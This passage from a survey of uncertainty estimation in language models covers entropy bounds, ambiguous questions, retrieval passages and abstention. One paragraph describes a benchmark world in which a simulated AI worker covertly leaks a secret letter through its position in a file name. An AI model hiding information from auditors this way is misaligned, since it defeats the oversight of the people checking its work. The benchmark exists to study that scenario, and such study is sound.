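First, high entropy guarantees a large divergence. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one of which is right, and the model's entropy is at least 0.50. Neither answer can then have a probability above 0.8, because a more lopsided split would have lower entropy. The divergence is therefore at least $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. At the maximum entropy of 0.69, both answers have a probability of 0.5 and the divergence is 0.69.

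Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because a model can be confident and wrong. But each confident mistake adds a large loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. If the entropy is below about 0.2, one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, and the loss is at least 3.0. If the model's average loss over all questions is 0.3, at most 10% of the questions can be confident mistakes. If the model is this confident on 80% of the questions, at least 87.5% of its confident answers are right.

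The second theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how well the model does overall. By the same calculation, every confident answer could be wrong on a harder task with an average loss of 2.4. So even when each question has one right answer, a guarantee that holds on trivia may provide no assurance on a task the model is bad at.

Another signal in the paper is the disagreement among several models, measured as the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It can't exceed the entropy of the models' averaged answer distribution, so strong disagreement implies high entropy, and the first theorem applies.

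### Why the same spread can mean knowledge or ignorance

When a question may have several valid answers, no function of the model's distribution can measure the divergence. For any distribution $m$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be exactly $m$, making the divergence zero. Or the only right answer might be the one that $m$ ranks last. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$ under $m$, so the divergence is at least $\log K$. Any number computed from $m$, such as its entropy or highest probability, is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues call this the non-identifiability of epistemic uncertainty.

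One test question asks for one essential component of the fire triangle. The estimated true distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. Its entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers, so a perfect model would look almost as uncertain as possible. A system with a threshold tuned on trivia would withhold the model's answer, even though all three answers are correct.

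Now suppose we ask a model which component of the fire triangle a fire blanket cuts off. If the model answers heat, fuel and oxygen with those same three probabilities, it is guessing. Only oxygen is right, so the divergence is $-\log 0.29$, or 1.24, while the entropy is still 1.09.

Ensembles have the same problem. Three models could each put all their probability on a different component of the fire triangle. They would disagree as much as possible, but their averaged answer would be close to the true distribution.

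The proof covers only signals computed from the distribution of answers. A person who reads both questions can see that one of them accepts several answers, and a method that also looks at the question might do the same. The proof also doesn't rule out a probe, since internal activations may contain more information than the output does.

The result also depends on the amount of ambiguity being unknown. If every question were known to have three equally valid answers, spread would be informative again, but in the opposite direction. A model that divided its probability evenly among the three would match the true distribution, so low entropy would indicate a large divergence from it.

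### A test on questions with counted answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and used a language model to reword each one so that it asked for exactly one answer. They then estimated the answer distributions by counting how often English Wikipedia states each fact. A search found passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact, since a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without stating that he founded the company.

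The counts for the fire triangle were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The counts for a princess in *Frozen* were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The researchers dropped questions with a zero count for any answer, which left 468 questions in the set they call MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

They sampled 30 answers to each question from each model, grouped them by meaning and computed the divergence from the Wikipedia distribution. They measured success by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger divergence. Concordance works like AUROC, so 0.5 is again chance.

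On TriviaQA, where each question has one accepted answer, semantic entropy had a concordance of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 12B. Concordance fell to 0.52 and 0.55 on MAQA\*. It fell less on AmbigQA\*, to 0.61 and 0.66, probably because many of that dataset's questions have one dominant answer. When the uncertainty signal was disagreement among three different models, concordance fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.51 on MAQA\*.

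Larger models made the contrast sharper. These are the concordances of semantic entropy for four sizes of Gemma 3:

| Model size | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The small models had often learned none of the valid answers to a MAQA\* question, so their answers varied widely, and this variation was a fair sign that they had not learned the answer. The large models had learned more of the valid answers, which caused much of the variation in their answers. A team that upgraded its model and rechecked the signal only on trivia would see it improve, even though it had become much worse on MAQA\*.

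Probes also did worse on ambiguous questions, though the evidence here is weaker. Tomov and colleagues trained small neural networks on the models' activations to predict the divergence directly. For the three base models, concordance was 0.69 to 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.57 to 0.64 on MAQA\*. Simpler linear probes started lower on TriviaQA, and the one for Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.65 on both sets. The researchers conclude that the activations contain little information beyond the answer distribution. But with threefold cross-validation, each MAQA\* probe was trained on only about 312 questions, so a larger training set might well give a different result.

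The signals performed worse as the questions became more ambiguous, as measured by the entropy of the true answer distribution. On the most ambiguous questions, many signals had a concordance below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank in the wrong order. The theory predicts this when several answers are about equally likely and some models settle on one of them.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes a model settle on one answer. The tuned models gave the same answer nearly every time to most of the questions, including those with several valid answers, and their average divergence was higher than that of the untuned versions.

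### Whether a user needs the true frequencies

These results depend on the divergence being the right target, and for many users it isn't. Compare two models on the fire-triangle question. The first outputs "heat" 98% of the time and "fuel" or "oxygen" 1% of the time each. The second outputs "carbon" 10% of the time and otherwise follows the Wikipedia proportions. The first model is always right but has a divergence of 1.9, while the second is wrong 10% of the time but has a divergence of only 0.1.

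The first model is better for someone who just wants one component of the fire triangle. It also has the lower semantic entropy, 0.11 against 1.31 for the second. If one model behaved in these two ways on two different questions, ranking the questions by semantic entropy would be correct for this user but a mistake under the concordance test. This may explain some of the reversal on highly ambiguous questions, because a model that always gives the same valid answer has low entropy and a large divergence.

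The Wikipedia counts are also open to doubt, because how often people write about metformin is a poor guide to how suitable it is for a patient. But Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions and results when they counted in two other large text collections, and the scores fell further when they allowed for sampling error in the counts. They also cite evidence that models' probabilities correlate with such counts, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model given unlimited data would converge to them.

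The impossibility result still holds if we change the target to the chance of an invalid answer. A model that gives heat, fuel and oxygen probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 is never wrong when all three are valid, and is wrong 71% of the time when only oxygen is. Its entropy is the same in both cases. However, the change of target does put the size of the experimental effect in doubt, including the reversal.

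True probabilities matter more when the answers are possible outcomes and only one will happen. To avoid estimating them, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates three small worlds, in which a model has to predict peer-review decisions, company defaults or security audit results. In each world, a program draws hidden facts, a fixed rule determines the outcome, and a plain-English memo reveals some of the facts. The exact probability of an outcome comes from adding up all the hidden states that fit the memo.

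In the audit, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by writing it at a certain position in a file name. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters and that the letter at that position is one of the eight. This match was certain if the worker leaked the secret, and otherwise had a chance of 8/26. The probability of a leak is therefore $1/(1+8/26)$, or about 0.76. Even a skilled reader of the memo couldn't give a better estimate, and a model that doesn't know the position rule may give a worse one.

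Dai and colleagues asked 16 models to state probabilities and measured how far these diverged from the exact values. They also varied the number of solved examples that two of the models saw. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced the divergence of Jev, a model built for decisions of this kind, from 0.248 to 0.203. GPT-5.6 Luna started closer to the exact values, but the same change increased its divergence from 0.199 to 0.411. The benchmark doesn't test the spread of sampled answers, but its exact probabilities would let researchers repeat Tomov and colleagues' comparison without relying on word counts.

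### Counting any valid answer as correct

Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what most people want from a question with several answers. Their dataset has 539 triplets, each made from one MAQA question. In every triplet, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks the context needed to answer it.

One of the questions with several answers is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The corresponding single-answer question might be "Which faction fought for Charles I in the English Civil War?", and the unclear one might be "Which faction fought for him in that war?" GPT-5 wrote the questions and human annotators checked them, which took the most work for the unclear ones. Of 592 drafts, the annotators accepted 348 unchanged, edited 218 and rejected 26. Questions within a triplet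 are similar in subject and style, so differences in their scores are easier to attribute to ambiguity than if the questions came from unrelated datasets.

The study covers 16 uncertainty signals and five models, and measures how well each signal works for withholding answers. Its measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It compares the area under the signal's curve of selective accuracy against coverage with the areas for random withholding and for a perfect signal, which would withhold every wrong answer first:

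$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{area for the signal}-\text{area for random withholding}}{\text{area for a perfect signal}-\text{area for random withholding}}.$$

A perfect signal has a PRR of 1, a useless one has a PRR of 0, and a reversed one usually has a negative PRR.

In the AUROC example, the third and fifth most confident of the five answers are wrong, so accuracy starts at 60%. Withholding the least confident answer raises it to 75%, withholding two gives 67%, and withholding three gives 100%, for an average of 75.4% over the four steps. A perfect signal would give 60%, 75%, 100% and 100%, an average of 83.8%. Random withholding would average 60%. The PRR is about 15.4/23.8, or 0.65. Goloburda and colleagues stop after withholding 75% of the answers, because a system that answers even fewer questions has little practical use.

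These are some of their results, averaged over the five models:

| Signal | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |

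Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. It was the best of the 16 signals on questions with one right answer, but on questions with several valid answers it did worse than semantic entropy and the plain probability of the answer. Someone who chose a signal by its results on single-answer questions would therefore have picked the wrong one for questions with several valid answers.

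All 16 signals got weaker on average, but none reversed, and none had a negative PRR on any model. This supports the suspicion that the reversal Tomov and colleagues found is partly due to their target. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Goloburda and colleagues didn't separately analyze the most ambiguous questions, where the reversal appeared.

The averages also combine very different results for different models. When questions had several valid answers, the PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, and hardly changed for Qwen 2.5 14B. It fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. The PRR of stated confidence fell even further for these two models, from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1.

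As in the Gemma results, the biggest losses were in the most capable models. These models make few mistakes, and most of the variation in their answers probably comes from valid alternatives. Having so few mistakes also makes the figures less certain. GPT-4.1 got only 28 questions wrong among those with a single answer and 44 among those with several, so a few unusual cases could change its PRR considerably.

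Not every study finds a large loss. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who built MAQA and found that entropy and agreement remained reliable on questions with several answers. This may be because, as Tomov and colleagues point out, Yang and colleagues asked models to give all the valid answers at once. A model that has learned the complete list can repeat it every time, so variation is again a sign of missing knowledge.

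### Opposite errors from the two kinds of ambiguity

Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ valid answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of $\log N$. With ten desert animals to choose from, "camel" has an uncertainty of 2.3. If a question has only one valid answer and the model gives a wrong one with a probability of 0.5, that answer has an uncertainty of only 0.69, so the wrong answer is scored as less uncertain than the valid one. Signals based on agreement have the same problem.

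Unclear questions tend to have the opposite effect. The model picks one interpretation and answers as though the question had been clear. If it picks the same interpretation every time, its samples agree and the probability of the answer is high. In Goloburda and colleagues' plots for Gemma 3 12B, answers to unclear questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear ones. The right response to an unclear question, as to one with a false premise, is to point out the problem, but three of the five models never asked for clarification or declined to answer, and the other two did so in at most 3.5% of cases. This is partly because the prompt told the models to provide only the answer, and a system that invited them to ask questions might get a higher rate.

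These two errors make the threshold hard to adjust. A stricter threshold withholds more of the confident guesses about unclear questions, but also more of the valid answers to questions like the one about desert animals. A looser threshold withholds fewer of both. When all three types of question were mixed together, no signal had an average PRR above 0.426.

Stated confidence was a partial exception. It was the best of the 16 signals on the mixture of single-answer and unclear questions for both Qwen 2.5 14B (0.528) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.530). Goloburda and colleagues suggest that some models can recognise a question as unclear when rating their answer, even though they didn't object to it when answering. But for the Llama model, the same signal was nearly useless on questions with several valid answers.

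### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

If one score can't distinguish a well-informed model from an ignorant one, a system could try to estimate ambiguity and ignorance separately. Hou and colleagues do this with clarification ensembles. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the system samples answers to each. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the formula behind the method. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for a clarification and $H$ for the entropy of the answers,

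$$H(\text{answers}\mid x)=\underbrace{H(\text{answers}\mid x)-\operatorname{E}_c[H(\text{answers}\mid x,c)]}_{\text{attributed to ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_c[H(\text{answers}\mid x,c)]}_{\text{attributed to ignorance}}.$$

Their example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. Suppose the model always answers "the Yankees" when the question is clarified to mean teams, and always "Yogi Berra" when it is clarified to mean players. If the two readings are equally likely, the total entropy is 0.69. No entropy remains after clarification, so the method attributes all of it to ambiguity. If the question had mentioned teams from the start and the model had given "the Yankees" and "the Cardinals" equally often, the total would also be 0.69. Clarifying would not reduce it, so the method would attribute all of it to ignorance.

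The non-identifiability proof doesn't rule this out, because the method also collects answers to questions other than the original. But the method helps only with unclear questions. A request to name a desert animal needs no clarification but has many correct answers, so their variety stays in the second term and counts as ignorance. The problem that Tomov and colleagues describe therefore remains.

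Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but change how they measure the spread of the answers. Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, while their method uses degrees of similarity, so "extremely high" and "somewhat high" can count as partly alike.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that answers are a poor measure of ambiguity because they also depend on what the model knows. A model that doesn't know the subject may give the same guess under every interpretation, which hides real ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that differ slightly in wording but mean the same thing, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. To check for such effects, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, using a smaller model reduced the AUROC for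 telling ambiguous questions from clear ones by up to 4.2 percentage points, although the ambiguity of the questions had not changed.

Their alternative generates clarifications instead of answers, merges those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the remaining interpretations. Across three benchmarks, its best version averaged an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The AUROC gain came mainly from questions about images and requests to turn a question into a database query. On AmbigQA, the two approaches were practically tied. The method inherits any failure of the model that writes the clarifications, and Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude clear questions with several valid answers.

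They also report that their ambiguity estimates correlate less with estimates of ignorance, and they count this as a success because the two should be independent. That independence is doubtful for real questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that all five of their models were less accurate on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA than on the others, even though the grader accepted any of the listed answers. Ambiguous questions may be about harder subjects, in which case good estimates of ambiguity and ignorance would show some correlation.

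*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents a method for finding which words make a question unclear. In "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", both "tallest building" and "the city" need clarifying. The method clarifies the phrases in every combination and credits each phrase with the average reduction in entropy from clarifying it. This average is the phrase's Shapley value, a measure economists use to divide a joint payoff among the people who produced it. The values add up to the total that a clarification ensemble would attribute to ambiguity, and the system can use them to choose what to ask the user about.

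With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, the method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.607 for clarification ensembles and 0.572 for semantic entropy. On AmbiEnt, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the method scored 0.777 with GPT-5.4 mini and the ensembles scored 0.554. But when GPT-5.4 mini wrote and grouped the answers on AmbigQA, the ensembles were slightly ahead. Even an AUROC of 0.658 means that, given a clear question and an ambiguous one, the method rates the clear one as more ambiguous about a third of the time. A system that relied on it would often ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

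The low figure for semantic entropy fits the earlier experiments. Ambiguity can make semantic entropy an unreliable signal of error without making it a good detector of ambiguity, because unclear questions don't consistently raise or lower the score.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues keep the ordinary uncertainty signals and add a classifier that estimates how likely a question is to be ambiguous. In one version, this estimate sets the weights of two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. With Qwen3 14B, this version raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

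Ambiguous questions may help explain the gain on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that they make up about 16% of the dataset. One example is the question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing, are acceptable answers. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. A version that accounted for ambiguity reduced this to 0.0%.

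It is less clear that recognising ambiguity produced these gains. The classifier was weak (AUROC roughly 0.61 to 0.73), but using it helped more than using the true ambiguity labels. With the true labels in the same two-predictor design, the PRR of semantic entropy was only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

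Another explanation is that the classifier's output contains other information about errors. The results for a signal based on repeated prompting suggest this, since its PRR on TriviaQA rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the classifier but was 0.196 with the true labels. When the error predictor already had all six uncertainty signals, adding the classifier in this way raised the PRR only from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. The researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report these results, and they acknowledge that this may make the scores too high.

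## Experiments that add documents to the question

A passage supplied with a question may support the model's answer, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out how an uncertainty score should respond in each case, then measured how seven existing scores responded.

### Five conditions for a sound score

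The conditions compare a model's answer and its uncertainty before and after it sees a passage. Suppose the model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium, and the passage gives the right answer, Old Trafford. If the model answers "Old Trafford" both times, uncertainty should fall because the passage confirms what it had learned. If it answers "Wembley Stadium" both times, uncertainty should rise because the passage contradicts its answer. If the model changes its answer, uncertainty should fall when it switches from Wembley to Old Trafford and rise when it does the reverse.

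The fifth condition covers irrelevant passages. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but the model gets the passage about the stadium. If its answer doesn't change, its uncertainty should stay about the same.

These conditions assume that the passage is true and doesn't contradict itself. The two conditions for changed answers then follow from the premise that a wrong answer should have higher uncertainty than a right one. The other three conditions are based on intuition.

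Soudani and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. One of these, PopQA, consists of questions about entities in Wikidata, many of them obscure. Here are the average semantic entropies for Llama 2 on PopQA, with passages found by a neural search model called Contriever:

| Answer from memory | Answer with the passage | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
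|---|---|---|---|
| right | same right answer | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| wrong | same wrong answer | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| wrong | right | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| right | wrong | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |

(These values are higher than in the Paris example because this version of semantic entropy averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups without weighting them.)

Semantic entropy fell in all four rows, so it passed the two conditions where it should fall and failed the two where it should rise. The other six scores mostly did the same, though some rose, as they should, on TriviaQA when a right answer became wrong. For this test the researchers compared answers with the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as contradicted even if the passage didn't mention the subject. They got similar results when they used a classifier to compare each answer with the passage instead.

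In the bottom row, average semantic entropy falls from 4.19 for the right answers to 3.41 for the wrong answers that replace them. A system that withholds answers scoring above 4 would therefore withhold a right answer with the average score and release a wrong one with the average score. But failing these conditions doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse, since lowering every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. With the passage present, answers that changed from wrong to right still had lower uncertainty on average (3.01) than those that changed from right to wrong (3.41). The overall AUROC was 0.638, which is weak but above chance.

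### Lower uncertainty from an irrelevant passage

To vary the quality of the passages, Soudani and colleagues used three search methods, the passage known to be right, and a passage drawn at random from the collection. BM25 is a standard keyword search, and a reranker reorders its results with a second model. These are averages on PopQA:

| Passage | Semantic entropy, Llama 2 | Semantic entropy, Mistral | Distinct meanings, Mistral |
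|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 | 4.18 |
| Random | 4.37 | 3.73 | 1.08 |
| BM25 | 3.45 | 3.68 | 1.16 |
| Contriever | 3.30 | 3.53 | 1.17 |
| BM25 with reranker | 3.13 | 3.41 | 1.11 |
| Right passage | 3.19 | 3.26 | 1.08 |

The last column is a smoothed count of the different meanings among ten sampled answers. By this measure, a random passage made Mistral's answers agree exactly as much as the right passage did. The researchers conclude that any passage, relevant or not, lowers measured uncertainty. There are exceptions, such as Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where a random passage raised semantic entropy slightly, from 4.39 to 4.48.

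In the test of the fifth condition, which used PopQA questions where Mistral gave the same answer with and without a random passage, semantic entropy hardly changed (3.98 to 4.02). Over all questions it fell from 5.66 to 3.73, so the fall must come from questions where the model changed its answer, or at least its wording. A random passage can't have supplied a better answer, but Mistral may have switched to a stock reply, such as a remark that the passage didn't contain the answer, and repeated it in every sample.

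Other systems do refuse to answer when given irrelevant text. In *I Don't Know* (2026), those built on a GPT model answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs, and those built on a Mistral model did so in all 120. Each set of 120 runs covered only 30 questions, each run through four versions of the system. If something similar happened on PopQA, much of the low uncertainty belonged to refusals, which wouldn't mislead anyone. But Soudani and colleagues told their models that they must answer, which should have made refusals rarer. Refusals also wouldn't explain why uncertainty fell when a model kept the same wrong answer.

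The prompts also differed in that only the one with a passage limited answers to ten tokens. Shorter answers tend to have higher probability, so the limit may explain some of the fall.

### A correction from a fact-checking model

Soudani and colleagues also tried to repair the scores. Their best correction uses MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge how well a document supports a statement. With $U$ for the original uncertainty, the corrected value is

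$$U' = (1.20 - 0.05\,e - 0.05\,g_{\text{old}} - 0.90\,g_{\text{new}})\,U,$$

where $e$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the passage's support for the answer from memory and for the new answer. All three run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the coefficients on separate validation questions.

If the model repeats an answer that the passage fully supports, the multiplier is 0.20. If it switches from an unsupported answer to a supported one, the multiplier is 0.30. If it repeats or switches to an unsupported answer, the multiplier is 1.15.

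On PopQA with Contriever's passages, this raised the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy from 0.638 to 0.725. The gain was smaller for Mistral (0.685 to 0.701), and on TriviaQA Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.788 to 0.777.

The correction improves ranking but does little for the failed conditions. Multiplying the average uncertainty for a repeated wrong answer by 1.15 gives 3.89, still below the 4.10 from before the model saw a passage. The share of such questions on which uncertainty rose stayed at 31.5% for Llama 2. AUROC probably improves because the correction greatly reduces the score for supported answers, and that reduction depends almost entirely on MiniCheck. In effect, the corrected score combines the model's uncertainty with a separate measurement of support.

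### Misleading passages

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and newer models might handle passages differently. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Fanar 9B, a model specialised in Arabic. They asked each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had written to suggest a plausible wrong answer. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

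The uncertainty score in this study comes from the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If the $K$ highest raw scores are $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the uncertainty at that token is

$$\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)},$$

so high raw scores mean low uncertainty. In one example, the question was who the president of the United States is, and the context claimed that a fictitious "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election. Qwen repeated the claim, and its first token had a raw score of 45.3. When the context merely told the model to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know, and the highest raw score was 23.3.

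With correct passages, the models gave mostly right answers to many questions they had mostly gotten wrong without them, and their uncertainty fell. Uncertainty also fell when misleading passages changed their answers to many questions from mostly right to mostly wrong. All three models had lower uncertainty when giving the wrong answer from the passage than when giving the right answer from memory, and the difference was largest in Gemma.

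This comparison covers only the questions on which the passage changed the outcome, so it doesn't show how confident the models were when they resisted a false passage. Also, adding the same constant to every raw score lowers the measured uncertainty without changing any of the probabilities, so some of the difference between conditions may not reflect a difference in token probabilities.

A more basic problem is that the prompt told the models to answer only from the sources. A model that repeated a false claim from them was following its instructions, and its high confidence was an error only if confidence was meant to measure whether the claim was true, rather than whether the sources contained it. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes that outperformed most of the direct uncertainty scores, but the AUROCs they report are for questions without added passages, so these results don't show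 that a probe would catch errors caused by misleading text.

Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated when models answer from retrieved passages. *NOVA* (2026) measured it in four models and found average calibration errors above 0.4.

### True answers and supported answers

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point out that a claim can be true without support from the retrieved documents, or supported but false. The stadium question can produce every combination:

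| Passage | Answer | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Old Trafford as the stadium | Old Trafford | yes | yes |
| Covers the club's early history only | Old Trafford | yes | no |
| Wrongly names Wembley as the stadium | Wembley | no | yes |
| Names Old Trafford as the stadium | Wembley | no | no |

Anyone who fits or tests a signal has to decide how to label the two middle rows. If the labels come from a trivia answer key, they reflect truth, so the second row counts as a success and the third as a failure. Annotators who compare the answer with the passage would reverse both labels.

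The choice can matter a lot even if the middle rows are uncommon. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are true and supported, 20 are true but unsupported, 5 are supported but false, and 15 are neither. A signal that detects truth perfectly gives all 80 true answers one score and all 20 false answers a lower one. Its AUROC for truth is 1. For support, the 65 supported and 35 unsupported answers form 2,275 pairs. The signal ranks 900 of these correctly, ranks 100 the wrong way round and ties on 1,275, so its AUROC is only 0.68. Better training on the same labels wouldn't raise this figure, because the signal already separates true answers from false ones perfectly.

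The right label depends on the use. Someone checking a summary against a contract needs to know whether the contract supports the summary, even if the contract itself contains a mistake. Someone asking a search system a medical question needs a true answer, and usually a source they can check.

### Whether the passage is sufficient

Before a model answers a question, a system can check whether the passage contains enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage that places Ali in Paris is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

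The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a passage that wrongly names Wembley as the stadium still counts as sufficient. A system can therefore check sufficiency in use, when it has no answer key. Sufficiency also differs from support, which depends on the particular answer. A model can misread a sufficient passage and give an unsupported answer. On 115 human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text was correct 81% of the time, even though that method uses the answer key.

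Standard test sets contain many insufficient passages. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well with sufficient passages but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient.

Yet withholding every answer based on an insufficient passage would discard many correct ones, because leading models still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of such cases. Memory explains only some of these successes, since others remained after the researchers removed the questions that the model could answer without a passage. An insufficient passage can still help, for instance by supplying one of two needed facts when the model has learned the other.

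Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency judgment and the model's confidence to decide when the model should answer. This raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The two inputs complement each other because a model can be confident without an adequate passage and can still answer wrongly when it has one.

### Combining memory and documents

*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, notes that it is hard to isolate retrieval's contribution to a model's uncertainty, because the answer depends on the model's own knowledge as well as on the passage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*, control both. They sampled ten answers to each question without a passage. If at least seven were correct, they counted the answer as available from memory, and if none were, as unavailable. They dropped the questions in between, then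 supplied different passages to create four cases:

| Model has learned an answer? | Passage contains an answer? | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes, a different one | follow the passage |
| no | yes | follow the passage |
| yes | no | answer from memory |
| no | no | abstain |

One experiment created conflicts between a passage and the model's memory by replacing the right answer in the passage with a false one. The song "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" comes from the film *Mahogany*, but the altered passage names *Topaz*. A model that answers "Topaz" is marked correct, on the assumption that the supplied text is true and more up to date than the model's memory. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a model that repeated a planted falsehood was marked wrong. A signal that predicts "errors" well under one scoring rule would have to rank these answers the opposite way to do so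 under the other.

When the passage didn't contain an answer, most methods did well either when the model could answer from memory or when it couldn't, but not both. Methods that encouraged answering made up answers when the model didn't know them, and methods that encouraged abstention held back answers it did know. Kim and colleagues got the best overall results by training models on examples of all four cases, though these models still answered from memory less often than models trained always to answer.

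How often the model answered wrongly depended heavily on the kind of irrelevant passage in its training data. Some passages were random text, and others were highly ranked search results that lacked the answer. With both kinds in training, Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers to 12% of TriviaQA questions. Replacing the search results with more random text raised that figure to 26%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 69%. Learning to abstain when the text was obviously irrelevant didn't teach the model to abstain when the text looked relevant but lacked the answer.

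*I Don't Know* found a similar contrast in an ordinary GPT system with no special training. The system almost always refused to answer when the text was irrelevant, yet it gave confident answers to 19 of the 30 questions when the text was relevant but incomplete. A team that tests its abstention rule on random passages could easily conclude that the rule works, then find that it fails on the passages a search engine returns.

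When documents are available, a signal of parametric knowledge can still help decide whether to search them at all. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, asked models for their confidence in a provisional answer and fetched documents only when that confidence was low. Averaged over six datasets and three model families, this method scored 0.483 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. It also fetched 20% fewer passages than always searching. But stated uncertainty only modestly predicted which questions would benefit from searching, with an AUROC of 0.628.

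### Signals built for questions with documents

In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) designed an uncertainty signal specifically for answering questions from a passage. They begin with the same split of cross-entropy that Tomov and colleagues used for ambiguous questions, applied to one token at a time. The true distribution is unknown, so they replace it with that of an ideal version of the same model, given the best possible prompt.

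The two versions share the matrix $W$ that converts final-layer activations into raw scores for tokens. If their activations $h^*$ and $h$ are close, their raw scores must be close, and so must their probabilities. This gives the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)\le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|,$$

where $p^*$ is the ideal version's distribution and $p$ the actual model's.

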